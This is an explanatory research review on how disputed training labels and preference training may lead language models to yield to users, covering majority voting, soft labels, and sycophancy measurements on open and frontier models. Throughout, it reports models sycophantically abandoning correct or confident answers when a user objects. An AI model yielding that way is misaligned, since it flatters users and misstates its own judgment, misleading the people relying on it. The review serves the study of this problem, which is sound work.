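# How disputed training labels affect whether a language model yields to its users

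## What are contested labels, and how might they teach a model to yield?

A large language model learns to write from examples, some of which have labels, or judgments that human annotators attach to a piece of text. A label may mark a comment as offensive or an act as wrong, or pick the better of two replies. On many such tasks, annotators who follow the same instructions label the same item differently, which researchers call annotator disagreement. Some of this disagreement comes from error, and some arises because the question is contested, meaning that informed people disagree about it and no answer key settles it.

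Language models also tend to drop an answer when a user objects to it. This may be unrelated to disputed labels, but a model that learns from such labels might hold the resulting judgments weakly, or might learn that telling users what they want to hear is rewarded on disputed matters.

Suppose ten annotators read a comment from an internet forum. Six label it "offensive" and four label it "not offensive". The data set keeps only the label "offensive", and a model trains on it. Later, a user shows the model the same comment and asks whether it is offensive. The model says it is, and the user replies, "I don't think it is."

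### From ten votes to one label

Real data sets contain similar votes. *Towards non-toxic landscapes* (2019) used 160,000 comments from Wikipedia talk pages. About ten crowd workers rated each comment on a five-point scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy". To get a yes-or-no label, the study counted a comment as toxic if it had at least three toxic ratings and more toxic ratings than healthy ones. Under that rule, a comment that three people rated toxic, two healthy and five neither counts as toxic.

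A larger collection initially keeps the split between raters. Hugging Face's *Civil Comments*, a data set page, covers about two million comments from news sites and gives each a toxicity value equal to the fraction of annotators who found it toxic. Three to ten raters saw each comment, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI that detects toxic comments*, and some comments had many more. But the prediction contest that used the collection reduced these values to yes or no, with a cut-off of 0.5, according to Hugging Face's *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*. The forum comment would have a value of 0.6 and count as toxic, just like a comment that all ten raters found toxic.

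A majority label is the label most annotators chose, kept as the item's only label after the minority votes are discarded. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes this "majority wins" system as a common way to resolve disagreement, along with procedures in which annotators talk until they agree or a tie-breaker decides. Some teams instead remove the items their annotators disagree on. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers with annotation experience. Several thought that items in their own data were truly ambiguous, but they still produced one label per item because the next step in their project needed one.

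### Where labels enter training

Developers train most current models in stages, and *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) lists three as standard. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across a vast body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion of these words and fragments for a family of models whose data and code are all public. No annotator has reviewed text on that scale, but it includes many arguments about what is offensive, and in some of them people back down.

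Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the pretrained model to imitate example replies. These examples can come from old labelled data sets. *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?* (2024) describes one source, Flan V2, whose makers wrote templates by hand to turn existing labelled data into instructions with replies. Such a template could turn the forum comment into a request ("Is this comment offensive?") with the reply "Yes", leaving out the four dissenting votes.

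In preference training, raters compare replies, and training moves the model toward the ones they prefer. Some methods do this directly, and others use a reward model, a second model that learns from the raters' comparisons to score replies. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The raters judge how the assistant behaves as well as what it says about the comment, so they can disagree about either. One rater may prefer a reply that stands by the label "offensive", while another prefers one that gives way to the user.

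The stages overlap more than this outline suggests. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data into midtraining, a shorter stage on selected text that follows the main pretraining run. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) also lists 17 billion tokens (word fragments) of Flan instruction data in the midtraining mix for the earlier OLMo 2 models. So a habit of yielding that is already present when SFT begins could still have come from labelled data.

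### Why annotators split

The four annotators who found the comment inoffensive could have had quite different reasons, and only some of those reasons make the question contested.

Some annotators may have been careless. Harvey and colleagues call this error, and their interviewees mostly attributed it to tiredness or to shortcuts such as judging by keywords, and less to cheating. Annotators can also disagree with themselves. *Beyond Consensus*, a survey by Xu and Jurgens (2026), cites a finding that people gave inconsistent answers about a quarter of the time across four language tasks.

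The instructions may also be missing a rule. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the phrase "Berlin decided ..." as an example. Two careful annotators will differ on whether to mark Berlin as a place or an organization until somebody writes a rule. For the forum comment, the missing rule might be about whether swearing at nobody in particular counts.

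In other cases the instructions are clear, but the text lacks information the annotator needs. Khurana and colleagues mention a slur reclaimed by the group it once insulted. Whether it is hateful depends on who wrote it, which the annotator cannot see. Harvey and colleagues call this "impossibility" and distinguish it from unclear instructions, because rewriting the guidelines will not supply the missing fact.

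The remaining disagreements come from differences in taste or values. As Khurana and colleagues point out, nobody misunderstands the sentence "I hate boomers". People still disagree about whether boomers are a group that hate speech can target, and more context would not resolve that disagreement.

A stricter definition might reduce disagreement over labels, but it would have drawbacks. Harvey and colleagues list better instructions among the possible remedies for subjectivity. Kraus and Kroll are more doubtful. They describe a UCLA research team that pursued agreement on television violence ratings so hard that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Both positions seem right about different things. A rule can settle what a project will count as offensive, but the people who later use the model never agreed to it.

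*Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023) gives a rough estimate of how common each source of disagreement is in labels for offensive language. The researchers took tweets about covid-19, the US presidential election and Black Lives Matter, each labeled by five crowd workers, and had a trained linguist assign a likely reason for every split. Among the 1,518 tweets that divided the workers three to two, the linguist attributed 996 to subjectivity, 302 to ambiguous language such as sarcasm or metaphor, 218 to missing information and only 2 to sloppy work. Sloppy work was rare in large part because the workers were strictly screened. The other counts are less certain than they look, because the linguist inferred the reasons from the tweets without asking the workers who disagreed. A second linguist agreed with the first only moderately well, and about 40 percent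 of the tweets received more than one reason. The scheme also had no category for unclear instructions. Still, a near-even split over whether something is offensive probably reflects values more often than mistakes, at least where the workers have been checked. This would not hold for every task. Sandri and colleagues note that when people judge whether one sentence follows from another, disagreement comes more often from words with an underspecified meaning.

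### Pushback, yielding and sycophancy

Pushback is a user's objection to an answer the model has already given. A challenge such as "Are you sure?" gives no reason and no other answer. The reply "I don't think it is" also gives no reason, but on a yes-or-no question it states the opposite answer. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, treat asserting a different answer and only disputing the model's as separate kinds of pressure.

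A model yields when it moves toward the user's view, or drops its answer, after the user speaks, whether or not the change is justified. Sycophancy is yielding that the user's evidence or reasons do not justify. Researchers have used the term "sycophancy" loosely. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) traces it to 2022 work by Perez and colleagues, which presented it as a bias that RLHF produces, and notes that two later researchers switched to "agreeableness bias" between two versions of the same paper. The definition here leaves out the cause because the cause is in dispute.

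A model can have good reasons to yield. Its first answer may be wrong, and an objection can prompt it to check. The user may also know something the model does not, for instance that the writer of the comment belongs to the group the slur refers to. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) derives two requirements from this. The first is pressure independence, which means that the model's distribution over answers should stay the same whether or not the user asserts authority, given the same question and background evidence. The second is that the model should respond to evidence, because a model that ignored everything would meet the first requirement.

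Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, also distinguish a flip, in which a model gives up an answer it can reach on its own, from deference, in which it follows a confident user on a problem it cannot solve. This distinction applies only when the problem has a solution. The forum comment has none, so identifying sycophancy there requires another test. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes testing whether affirming the user displaces independent judgment, even if the model does not end up wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, similarly look for agreement where the context called for correction, qualification or resistance.

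If the model treats the user as an eleventh annotator, the tally moves from six against four to six against five, and the share for "offensive" falls from 60 percent to about 55. That is a reason to sound slightly less sure, but hardly a reason to call the comment harmless. A model that replies "people are divided on this one" has also moved toward the user, but this answer is arguably better than its original "offensive", which was too certain if it was wrong at all.

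### Two routes from disputed labels to yielding

The first way contested labels might teach a model to yield is by producing weak judgments. Here, a model's lead is the log-odds by which it prefers its own answer to the rival before the user speaks, and the push is the amount by which the user's statement reduces that lead. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) measures both. A model that gives "offensive" a probability of 60 percent has a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. At 95 percent, the lead is about 2.9. A push of 1 reverses the first judgment but not the second. If disputed labels produce small leads, almost any objection will change the model's answer, whether or not the objection is sound.

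However, the model is trained only on the majority label, not on the 60 percent split behind it, so the weakness would have to come from inconsistent labels across similar comments. Suppose the model cannot tell a class of comments apart, and any given annotator has a 60 percent chance of finding each one offensive. If ten annotators vote independently on each comment and ties count as offensive, the majority label will be "offensive" for about 83 percent of the class. The model then does best by predicting "offensive" with 83 percent probability, which gives a lead of about 1.6. With one annotator per comment the figure would stay at 60 percent, and with a hundred it would reach about 98. Majority voting therefore makes a split more lopsided without necessarily erasing it, and the size of the effect depends heavily on the number of votes behind each label.

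The second possible route is through preference training. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues give the usual argument that this training rewards replies people rate favorably, and people favor agreement. The hypothesis adds that this preference matters most when raters are split on the substance. Suppose ten raters compare a reply that stands by the label "offensive" with one that concedes to the user. On substance alone, they would vote six to four for standing firm. If two of the six choose the concession because it is more gracious, it wins six to four. Had all ten agreed that the comment was offensive, standing firm would still have won eight to two after the same two raters switched. Over many such comparisons, the model could learn to side with the user on the questions that divide people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a model may learn a broader link between agreement and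 reward even if raters don't favor agreement for its own sake, because most users' claims in the data are valid and agreeing with them is right.

If models learn to yield by the first route, a model should yield wherever it only slightly favors its answer, and a bare challenge may be enough. By the second route, a model could be quite sure of its answer when the user gives no opinion, and still concede once it knows what the user thinks. "Are you sure?" would then have less effect than "I don't think it is", because it gives the model no stated view to side with.

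### Two rival accounts

A rival account agrees that labels matter but predicts that disputed ones make a model yield less. Majority voting hides the dispute, so the model learns "offensive" as if everyone agreed and becomes overconfident. Khurana and colleagues hold that models collapse to a single view, typically because of majority labels or because preference training targets what most people like. On this account, a model should keep its answer about the forum comment under more pressure than the votes warrant. The practical advice also changes, because soft labels, which give each answer a share such as 60 percent offensive and 40 percent not, would make the model's confidence reflect the split more accurately but would also reduce its preference for the majority answer, which might make it more likely to yield.

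The other rival account does not involve labels. Yielding could be a general conversational habit that a model learns from text where people concede politely and from example replies where an assistant apologizes and starts again. Yang, Zehr and colleagues object that researchers have often repeated the claim that preference training is to blame without testing earlier stages, and *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) also traces yielding back to pretraining. If the habit is general, the six-to-four vote does not matter, and the model would yield just as readily on a comment that all ten annotators had called offensive, provided its lead was the same.

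A direct test would be to train two copies of one model on the same comments, one with labels from annotators who agreed and the other with labels from annotators who split, and then object to the answers of both. Nobody appears to have published that experiment. The available studies each examine one step in how disputed labels might lead a model to yield, usually as part of research on another question.

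## What does a model learn from labels that annotators dispute?

If disputed labels weaken a model's judgments, they should affect the probabilities the model gives its answers. Training adjusts the model, and so these probabilities, to reduce the total penalty over all examples. For labels, the penalty is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the label in the data. A model that gives "offensive" a probability of 60 percent receives a penalty of 0.51 when the label is "offensive" and 0.92 when it is "not offensive". Supervised fine-tuning of a chat model uses the same penalty, applied to each word fragment of the example reply.

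### Three ways to record ten votes

Take the forum comment with six votes for "offensive" and four against, and write q for the probability that the model gives to "offensive".

If the data keep only the majority label, the penalty is −ln q. This is 0.51 at q = 0.6, 0.05 at q = 0.95 and 0.01 at q = 0.99, and reaches zero only at q = 1. Each pass over the comment therefore raises q a little. The lead, ln(q/(1 − q)), grows without limit, but more and more slowly.

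If the data include one copy of the comment for each annotator, the ten penalties add up to −6 ln q − 4 ln(1 − q). This sum is smallest where its slope, −6/q + 4/(1 − q), is zero. That happens when 6(1 − q) = 4q, so q = 0.6 and the lead is ln 1.5, or about 0.4. Raising q further increases the penalty on the four dissenting copies by more than it reduces the penalty on the other six.

A soft label gives the penalty −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q). This is one tenth of the sum for the ten copies, so it is also lowest at q = 0.6. Raising q from 0.6 to 0.95 would increase the penalty from 0.67 to 1.23.

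*Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) proves a similar equivalence for any number of possible labels when training uses one randomly drawn vote per example on each pass. If p is the share of annotators who chose a label and q is the model's probability for it, the average slope of the penalty is q − p, the same as with soft labels. Random draws only add noise, which is greatest where annotators split most evenly.

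They also compared the treatments on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with many human labels each. The average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy was 0.070 with majority labels and 0.019 with soft labels or random votes. Accuracy hardly differed, at about 86 and 87 percent. A single vote, repeated often enough, works much like a majority label, which matters for text collections that have only one label per comment. When they kept the same randomly drawn vote for 50 passes instead of drawing a new one each time, the penalty against the full set of human labels rose from 0.50 to 0.67, not far from the 0.73 that majority labels gave.

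Real models miss these targets, partly because each example gets few votes. If 60 percent of the public would find a comment offensive, three randomly chosen raters will all agree 28 percent of the time, and the soft label will then show no dispute. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) keeps five listeners' votes on each recording but does not claim that they exactly match the wider population's distribution. Still, Pachinger and colleagues (*The 4th Workshop on Perspectivist Approaches to NLP*, 2025) relabeled 1,983 comments and concluded that five labels per comment help to distinguish real disagreement from annotators' mistakes.

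Models also have limited capacity. A model has no separate setting for each comment, so it must rely on features that many comments share, and its answer on one comment depends on the labels of similar ones. This can keep a model trained on majority labels from becoming certain. In the earlier example, the model cannot tell the comments apart and each annotator has a 60 percent chance of choosing "offensive". Majority labels from ten annotators then lead the model to give "offensive" a probability of 83 percent if every tie counts as "offensive". With three annotators per comment, which is common in research data, ties cannot occur and the probability is only 65 percent.

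| What the data contain | Probability of "offensive" with the lowest penalty | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label, on a comment the model can tell apart from others | 100% | grows without limit |
| Majority of ten votes, with ties counted as "offensive", across comments the model cannot tell apart | 83% | 1.6 |
| Majority of three votes, across comments the model cannot tell apart | 65% | 0.6 |
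| One copy per annotator, votes split 6–4 | 60% | 0.4 |
| Soft label of 60/40 | 60% | 0.4 |

A large model trained on the same data many times can memorize individual labels. It then belongs in the top row, at least for the comments it trained on.

### Training methods that keep the votes

Soft labels are the simplest form of disagreement-aware training. They require several votes on each comment but no record of who cast them, and they change only the training target, not the model's design.

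Other methods predict each annotator's labels separately. In one design that Xu and Jurgens describe, all annotators share an encoder, the part of the network that turns text into numbers, but each annotator has a separate output. Training adds up the penalties over all the individual labels in the data. On the forum comment, six outputs should come to favor "offensive" and four "not offensive". Each output could favor its label by a wide margin, even though the outputs as a group are split 60 to 40. This design needs a stable identifier for every annotator and a fair number of labels from each. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) gave outputs only to the 106 annotators who had labeled at least 50 of their training posts.

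When thousands of people have each labeled a little, Xu and Jurgens recommend learning a profile for each annotator, a list of numbers that the model combines with the text. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method with Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, putting the annotator's identifier in front of the text. Across five tasks, including offensiveness and politeness, and 2,614 annotators, the identifier improved predictions of individual ratings much more than the annotator's age, gender, race and education did. It also helped the model reflect disagreements between annotators. Neither helped with people who were absent from the training data, which is a serious limit for a chat model because that will be true of nearly all its users.

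A model can also learn to predict the whole distribution of votes on a comment. Xu and Jurgens give the typical loss function, which sums the errors on individual votes and adds a weighted term for the distance between the predicted and observed shares. Such a model can estimate what a population would say about a comment even if only some members of that population have labeled it. Training requires individual votes, with enough per comment for the observed shares to be meaningful.

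Some methods use every vote and still discard the disagreement. One family, dating to Dawid and Skene (1979), estimates how reliable each annotator is and infers a single hidden true label. Suppose each annotator finds the true label 70 percent of the time and both labels are equally likely beforehand. A vote of six to four for "offensive" then makes that label about 84 percent likely (log-odds of 1.7), and a vote of sixty to forty makes it almost certain. This is sensible where dissenters have misread the text, but on a contested question it has much the same effect as a majority vote, because it treats the dissent as error.

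### How well do models represent disagreement?

When a model is trained on majority labels, its uncertainty only weakly reflects how much annotators disagreed. Alies, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2025) tested this in *Measuring Label Ambiguity in Subjective Tasks using Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, using labels for sentiment in film reviews, emotion in online comments, and hate speech on the social network Gab. For each text, they calculated the entropy of the annotators' votes and of the model's probabilities. Entropy measures how evenly the votes or probabilities are spread across the labels, so the two values would rise together if models were less certain where people disagreed. The correlation was only 0.08 for sentiment and for emotion, and 0.04 for hate speech.

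Some of this weakness comes from the small number of votes. Two of the three data sets had only about three votes per text, so the annotators' entropy was a rough estimate that even a perfect model could not have matched closely. But the same kinds of model reached correlations of 0.29 to 0.38 with the same votes when they trained on soft labels, so the majority labels must account for much of the weakness.

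Alies and colleagues also averaged the predictions of five copies of a model, trained separately but still on majority labels. This raised the correlation to about 0.2 for sentiment and emotion, but only to 0.07 for hate speech. A plausible explanation is that each copy is fairly confident about the disputed texts, but chance partly decides which answer it favors, so the copies give different answers.

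Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, found a similar trace in 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers labeled each comment as sexist or not, and they disagreed on 34 percent. Classifiers trained on the majority labels called 12 to 14 percent of comments sexist when no annotator had, and 78 to 80 percent when all three had. The share rose gradually with the number of annotators who called a comment sexist, rather than jumping at the two votes needed for a majority, even though the classifiers never saw individual votes. Confident answers in both directions could also produce this gradual rise, so the classifiers' probabilities are more direct evidence of uncertainty. When a disputed comment was compared with a unanimous one, both chosen at random, the classifier's probability was closer to 50–50 on the disputed comment in 58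 to 65 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent by chance.

Soft labels make models less certain, but much of the added uncertainty is general rather than specific to disputed comments. In the same study, soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' labels on disputed comments in seven of eight comparisons, but moved them further away on unanimous comments in six. Models trained on soft labels scored 60 to 66 percent at telling the two kinds of comment apart, barely better than models trained on majority labels.

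Muhumuza and colleagues found the same combination in HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts that three crowd workers each labeled as hate speech, offensive or normal. They examined posts that two workers labeled hate speech and the third labeled offensive, or the reverse. In 73 percent of the pairs who chose different labels, both workers had highlighted substantially the same words as their reason, so most of these splits do not look like careless reading.

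When the classifier trained on majority labels got a disputed post wrong, its average confidence in the wrong answer was 0.71, although at most one of the three workers had given that answer. That confidence corresponds to a lead of at least 0.9. Average confidence was 0.65 with soft labels and 0.50 with a separate output per annotator. Accuracy on disputed posts was 58 percent with either majority or soft labels and 55 percent with separate outputs. The fall in confidence to 0.50 may overstate what the separate outputs learned about disagreement, since some of them trained on as few as 50 posts and would have added noise to the average.

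Muscato, Bushipaka and colleagues (2025) report in *Embracing Diversity* that classifiers scored better with soft labels than with majority labels. The classifiers judged whether news articles on controversial topics were for a claim, against it, neutral or off the subject, and three annotators had labeled each article. With RoBERTa-large, soft labels raised the F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false detections, from 57.2 to 61.9, and lowered the model's average confidence from 57 to 49 percent. Accuracy rose from 56.1 to 60.4 percent, but that is a difference of only six articles in a test set of 139. The study had also dropped the most disputed articles, those on which all three annotators chose different labels. With BERT-large, F1 rose from 33.8 to 46.8, but confidence also rose, from 40 to 46 percent. Soft labels evidently do not reduce the confidence of a model that learned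 little from the majority labels.

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition to predict both how annotators' votes split and how each annotator voted. Fifteen teams entered. The largest of the four data sets had nearly 19,000 short exchanges from Twitter and Reddit, in nine languages, which annotators had judged ironic or not. The best system's predictions of the share of "ironic" votes were off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for a baseline that predicted the same split for every exchange. For individual votes, the best system was wrong 28.9 percent of the time, compared with 31.6 percent for always guessing the most frequent label, and no other team did significantly better than that guess.

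The results were much better on two sets of 500 items where the same four people had labeled nearly everything. In one, where annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, the error rate fell from 34.5 percent for the baseline to 12.4 percent. The best systems on that set also used the annotators' written explanations, which make a vote far easier to predict. The three best systems overall first predicted each annotator's label, then added up the predictions to get the shares. The winning team found that examples of an annotator's earlier labels helped greatly and demographic details hardly at all, which fits what Orlikowski and colleagues saw. Every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data.

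Most of these systems were trained on annotators' votes. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2026), Ni, Fan and colleagues instead mainly tested how well general-purpose language models could predict disagreement from a prompt. They used models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters and compared RLHF models with related models trained through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check, for example in mathematics or code. On the texts that divided annotators most, the RLVR model's prediction was closer to the actual split among annotators in only 18 percent of comparisons. On randomly chosen texts, the results were mixed.

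Reasoning itself does not seem to be the cause. In 70 percent of comparisons, the RLHF models did better on the most divided texts when they reasoned step by step before answering. Ni and colleagues also read the reasoning on 40 texts where the two kinds of model gave different predictions. In 85 percent of cases, the RLVR models' reasoning focused on the annotation guideline, as though everyone would apply it the same way, while the RLHF models' reasoning covered how people from different backgrounds might react. Forty texts is a small sample, but the pattern is consistent with RLVR training, which uses problems with one right answer.

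These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but a newer one was no better at a related task. Bazaid and Zubiaga asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra how many of three annotators would call a comment sexist. Its answers separated disputed from unanimous comments in 54 to 62 percent of pairs, about as well as a simple classifier that counts words.

Ni and colleagues also fine-tuned two small classifiers on the share of annotators who chose each label. On hate speech, the better classifier's predictions had a correlation of 0.55 with the amount of disagreement, against 0.46 for the best language model. On choices between two chatbot replies, the small classifiers' correlations were 0.02 or less, while the best language model reached 0.23. Yet on the most disputed pairs of replies, the small classifiers came closest to the human shares, missing by 9 to 11 percentage points against 18 for the best language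 model. This low error doesn't show that they could recognize a disputed pair, because all those pairs had shares between one third and two thirds, and a classifier that always predicted one half would have missed by at most 17 points.

### Uncertainty and known disagreement

There are two different reasons a model may give a comment a 60 percent chance of being labeled offensive. It may be unsure whether everyone or no one would find the comment offensive, with the first slightly more likely. Or it may have learned that six in ten people find such comments offensive. Cross-entropy on single votes cannot distinguish the two, because in both cases the next vote has a 60 percent chance of being "offensive" and the penalty is the same. Careless annotation can also produce a 60 percent target, if four in ten annotators choose the wrong label.

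The difference matters once a user objects. Suppose the 60 percent comes from evidence worth n votes, and the model counts the user who finds the comment harmless as one more voter. The share for "offensive" becomes 0.6n/(n + 1). If n is 10, the share falls to 55 percent. If n is 1,000, it stays at 60 percent to the nearest whole number. If n is 1, because the model has hardly any evidence about such comments, it falls to 30 percent and the answer reverses. The lead before the objection is 0.4 in every case, but the justified push is 0.2 when n is 10, almost nothing when n is 1,000, and 1.3 when n is 1.

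Whether disputed labels produce weak judgments, and so yielding, depends on what the model learned from those labels. If the model is unsure, a user's objection is a reason to change its answer. But if it has learned how people divide on the question, its estimate should already account for disagreement, and one more objection is little reason to change it. Such a model also had little reason to answer with an unqualified "offensive" in the first place.

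Ni and colleagues use a similar 60–40 example to separate a model's confidence in its answers from its ability to predict disagreement. If the majority label counts as correct, a model that gives it with full confidence has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't reflect the 40 percent who disagree. Their measurements suggest that a model can often report more about a split than its answers reveal. They either asked the model what percentage of annotators would choose a label, or asked it ten times for the most likely label and counted the answers. On the most divided texts, the stated percentage was closer to the human share in 98 percent of comparisons. A model with full confidence that most people would choose "offensive" will give that answer all ten times, even if it could estimate the size of the minority.

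A classifier with a single output cannot express the difference between its own uncertainty and disagreement among people. A chat model can, by replying "I'm not sure" or "people are divided on this". But fine-tuning on one-word answers, even in a 60–40 mix, gives it no examples of either reply. It learns how often to give each answer, but the data doesn't include the reason for the mix.

### When do disputed labels leave a small lead?

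Training on soft labels or on copies of individual votes keeps the annotators' split in the targets, so the model's preferred label has only a small lead on disputed items. This training may also shrink leads on items annotators agree about, as it did with the Arabic comments. Smaller leads don't by themselves show that a model will yield more to its users. Majority voting removes the split from the targets, and with it the most direct way for a dispute to weaken the model's judgment.

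A model trained only on majority labels could still end up with somewhat weaker judgments on disputed comments, because similar comments receive inconsistent labels. Suppose a model can distinguish two classes of comments but can't tell apart the comments within each class. Each annotator has a 60 percent chance of calling a comment in the first class offensive, and a 95 percent chance in the second. If each label is the majority vote of three annotators, the model's best predictions that a comment will be labeled offensive are 65 and 99 percent, or log-odds leads of 0.6 and 4.9. The model's judgment would therefore be far weaker on the disputed class.

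The measured differences are much smaller than the three-annotator calculation implies. Alies and colleagues found that under majority labels, model uncertainty correlated with annotator disagreement at only 0.04 to 0.08. Their models mostly made 14 passes over the data, which gave them ample opportunity to memorize it. Developers of chat models may use fewer passes, which should preserve more of the uncertainty, but larger models also memorize more readily. We can't tell from the evidence on classifiers which effect is stronger, and later training stages can make a chat model's answers more certain again. Reward models that learn from split preferences have a similar problem.

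A large lead is therefore most likely where each majority label is based on many votes, or where the model has memorized the labels. The answer it favors may not be the one most people would give, as the confident errors on HateXplain show. If a model with such a lead still gives way when a user says "I don't think it is", the cause must be how strongly the user's statement affects it rather than weak judgment.

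## Do models yield more when they are unsure, or when people disagree?

A model may change its answer because it only slightly favored that answer or because the user's pressure had a large effect. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* separates the two by calculating both from the probabilities a model gives to the options in a multiple-choice question.

### Lead, push and flip

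The model sees each question twice, once alone and once after a sentence such as "I think the answer is B." The two readings give the lead and the push:

lead = ln p(own answer) − ln p(B)

push = lead without the sentence − lead with the sentence

A flip, in which B becomes the model's answer, can happen only if the push is at least as large as the lead. With more than two options, even a larger push does not guarantee a flip, because a third option may end up ahead of B.

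Suppose the user's statement lowers the log-odds of the model's answer by 1. If the model initially gives its answer a probability of 90 percent, the log-odds fall from ln 9, or 2.20, to 1.20. This corresponds to a probability of about 77 percent, so the model keeps its answer. If it starts at 60 percent, the log-odds fall from 0.41 to −0.59, or about 36 percent, and the model changes its answer.

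| Probability of own answer before | Lead | After a push of 1 | After a push of 3 | After a push of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 36% (flips) | 7% (flips) | under 1% (flips) |
| 90% | 2.20 | 77% | 31% (flips) | 2% (flips) |
| 99% | 4.60 | 97% | 83% | 20% (flips) |

A low flip rate can therefore mean that users have little influence on a model, or only that the model started with large leads.

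The researchers tested 13 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in training, from five families of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The questions came from four data sets with answer keys. To measure yielding, they took the questions each checkpoint answered correctly and suggested a wrong option. They sorted these questions into five equal groups by lead.

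Post-training (SFT and everything after it) made the models much firmer, multiplying the typical lead by 2 to 20, depending on the family and the questions. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the released models gave their preferred answer a median probability of at least 0.89, but they were right only 57 to 71 percent of the time. When the suggestion came in the same message as the question, the lead was several times larger in the firmest group than in the loosest, while the push differed by at most a factor of two or three. Flips were therefore much rarer on firm answers. The released models also flipped less often than their pretrained versions, although the suggestion pushed them at least as much.

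Pretrained models already responded to who was speaking. Ten comparisons tested pairs of suggestion types, such as a professor's statement against that of a stranger who is nearly always wrong. In 196 of 200 cases, the same type pushed harder on both the pretrained and released models. But some of the push has little to do with deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't recommend an answer, yet on MMLU it produced between half and all of the push of a professor's statement that the answer was B.

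Firmness did less to prevent yielding when the user objected after the model had answered. When the user said only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," pretrained models mostly kept their answers. Released models dropped more than half of the answers they held least firmly and between 6 and 52 percent of those they held most firmly.

When the user instead replied "I think the answer is B", post-trained models switched to B on 61 to 100 percent of questions, compared with 12 to 52 percent when the same sentence was included with the question. For most of them, the size of the lead now hardly mattered. Every post-trained version of OLMo 2 gave up all of its firmest answers, Llama 3.1 Instruct and Mistral Instruct gave up nearly all of theirs, and the Tülu 3 versions gave up between a third and three quarters. Only Qwen2.5 Instruct fit the weak-judgment account, switching on nearly all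 of its loosest answers but only about a quarter of its firmest. Post-training seems to add much of this yielding, though pretrained Llama 3.1 also switched about half the time at every lead. Other studies of training stages disagree about the stage at which yielding begins.

Weak judgment doesn't explain why a model yields if it gives up its most confident answers as readily as its least confident ones. The result looks more like the second route from disputed labels to yielding, in which a model learns to side with users regardless of its own view. But these questions all had answers in an answer key, so the models were not responding to a dispute about the answer. If they learned to yield from disputed material, the habit had spread well beyond that material.

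The pretrained models also gave way to the bare challenge when a question had only two options, perhaps because objecting to one option then amounts to naming the other. This exception matters for yes-or-no labels, which also have only two options.

### Near a model's own boundary

Huang and Zhang tested eleven frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 240 short first-person stories. For each story, the model had to judge whether an action was wrong or acceptable. They measured certainty by asking each model the same question 21 times. They counted a model as sure if all 21 answers agreed, and a story as near the model's boundary if at least 4 answers went against the majority.

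Huang and Zhang then replayed a conversation containing the model's answer, a line from the user and a request to answer again. In a matched control, they deleted only the user's line, because an unsure model may change its answer without any pressure. For example, a model that splits 60 to 40 between two answers, and chooses independently each time, would abandon its majority answer in 40 percent of replays. The models changed their answers much less often than that, but they still changed some, so Huang and Zhang subtracted the control's rate of change from the rate under pressure.

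Across ten of the models, a fairly confident opposing opinion had an effect 39.7 percentage points larger on stories near the model's boundary than on stories the model was sure about. For a hedged challenge that stated no verdict, the difference was 36.5 points. Claude Opus 5 did not yield even near its boundary. Claude Sonnet 5 was at the other extreme. On its ten near-boundary stories, the opposing opinion changed its verdict 91.7 points more often than the control did, compared with 25.5 points over the whole set.

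Models also yielded on stories where they had seemed sure. The same opinion moved Claude Sonnet 5 by 17.5 points even on stories where all 21 answers had agreed. Such stories made up 175 to 223 of the 240, so their small effects added up to about half of the total effect in the three models that the opinion moved most. The models may have been less sure of some of these answers than they seemed. A model with a 13 percent chance of giving the opposite verdict could still give 21 identical answers, and its lead would be only 1.9 in log-odds, which a push of 2 would overcome.

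These frontier models are more like Qwen2.5 Instruct than like the other small models, because they yielded less when they were more certain, even when the user stated the opposite verdict. The reason is unclear because the two studies differ in many other ways, including model size and type of question.

Certainty also can't explain which models yield most. The ranking of models under opposing opinions was almost unrelated to their ranking under challenges that stated no verdict (correlation −0.01). GPT-5 mini moved 38.1 points under the fairly confident opinion and 4.7 under the hedged challenge, while Claude Haiku 4.5 moved 13.1 and 21.7. Each model's certainty about the stories was the same in both cases, so the wording must have affected the models differently.

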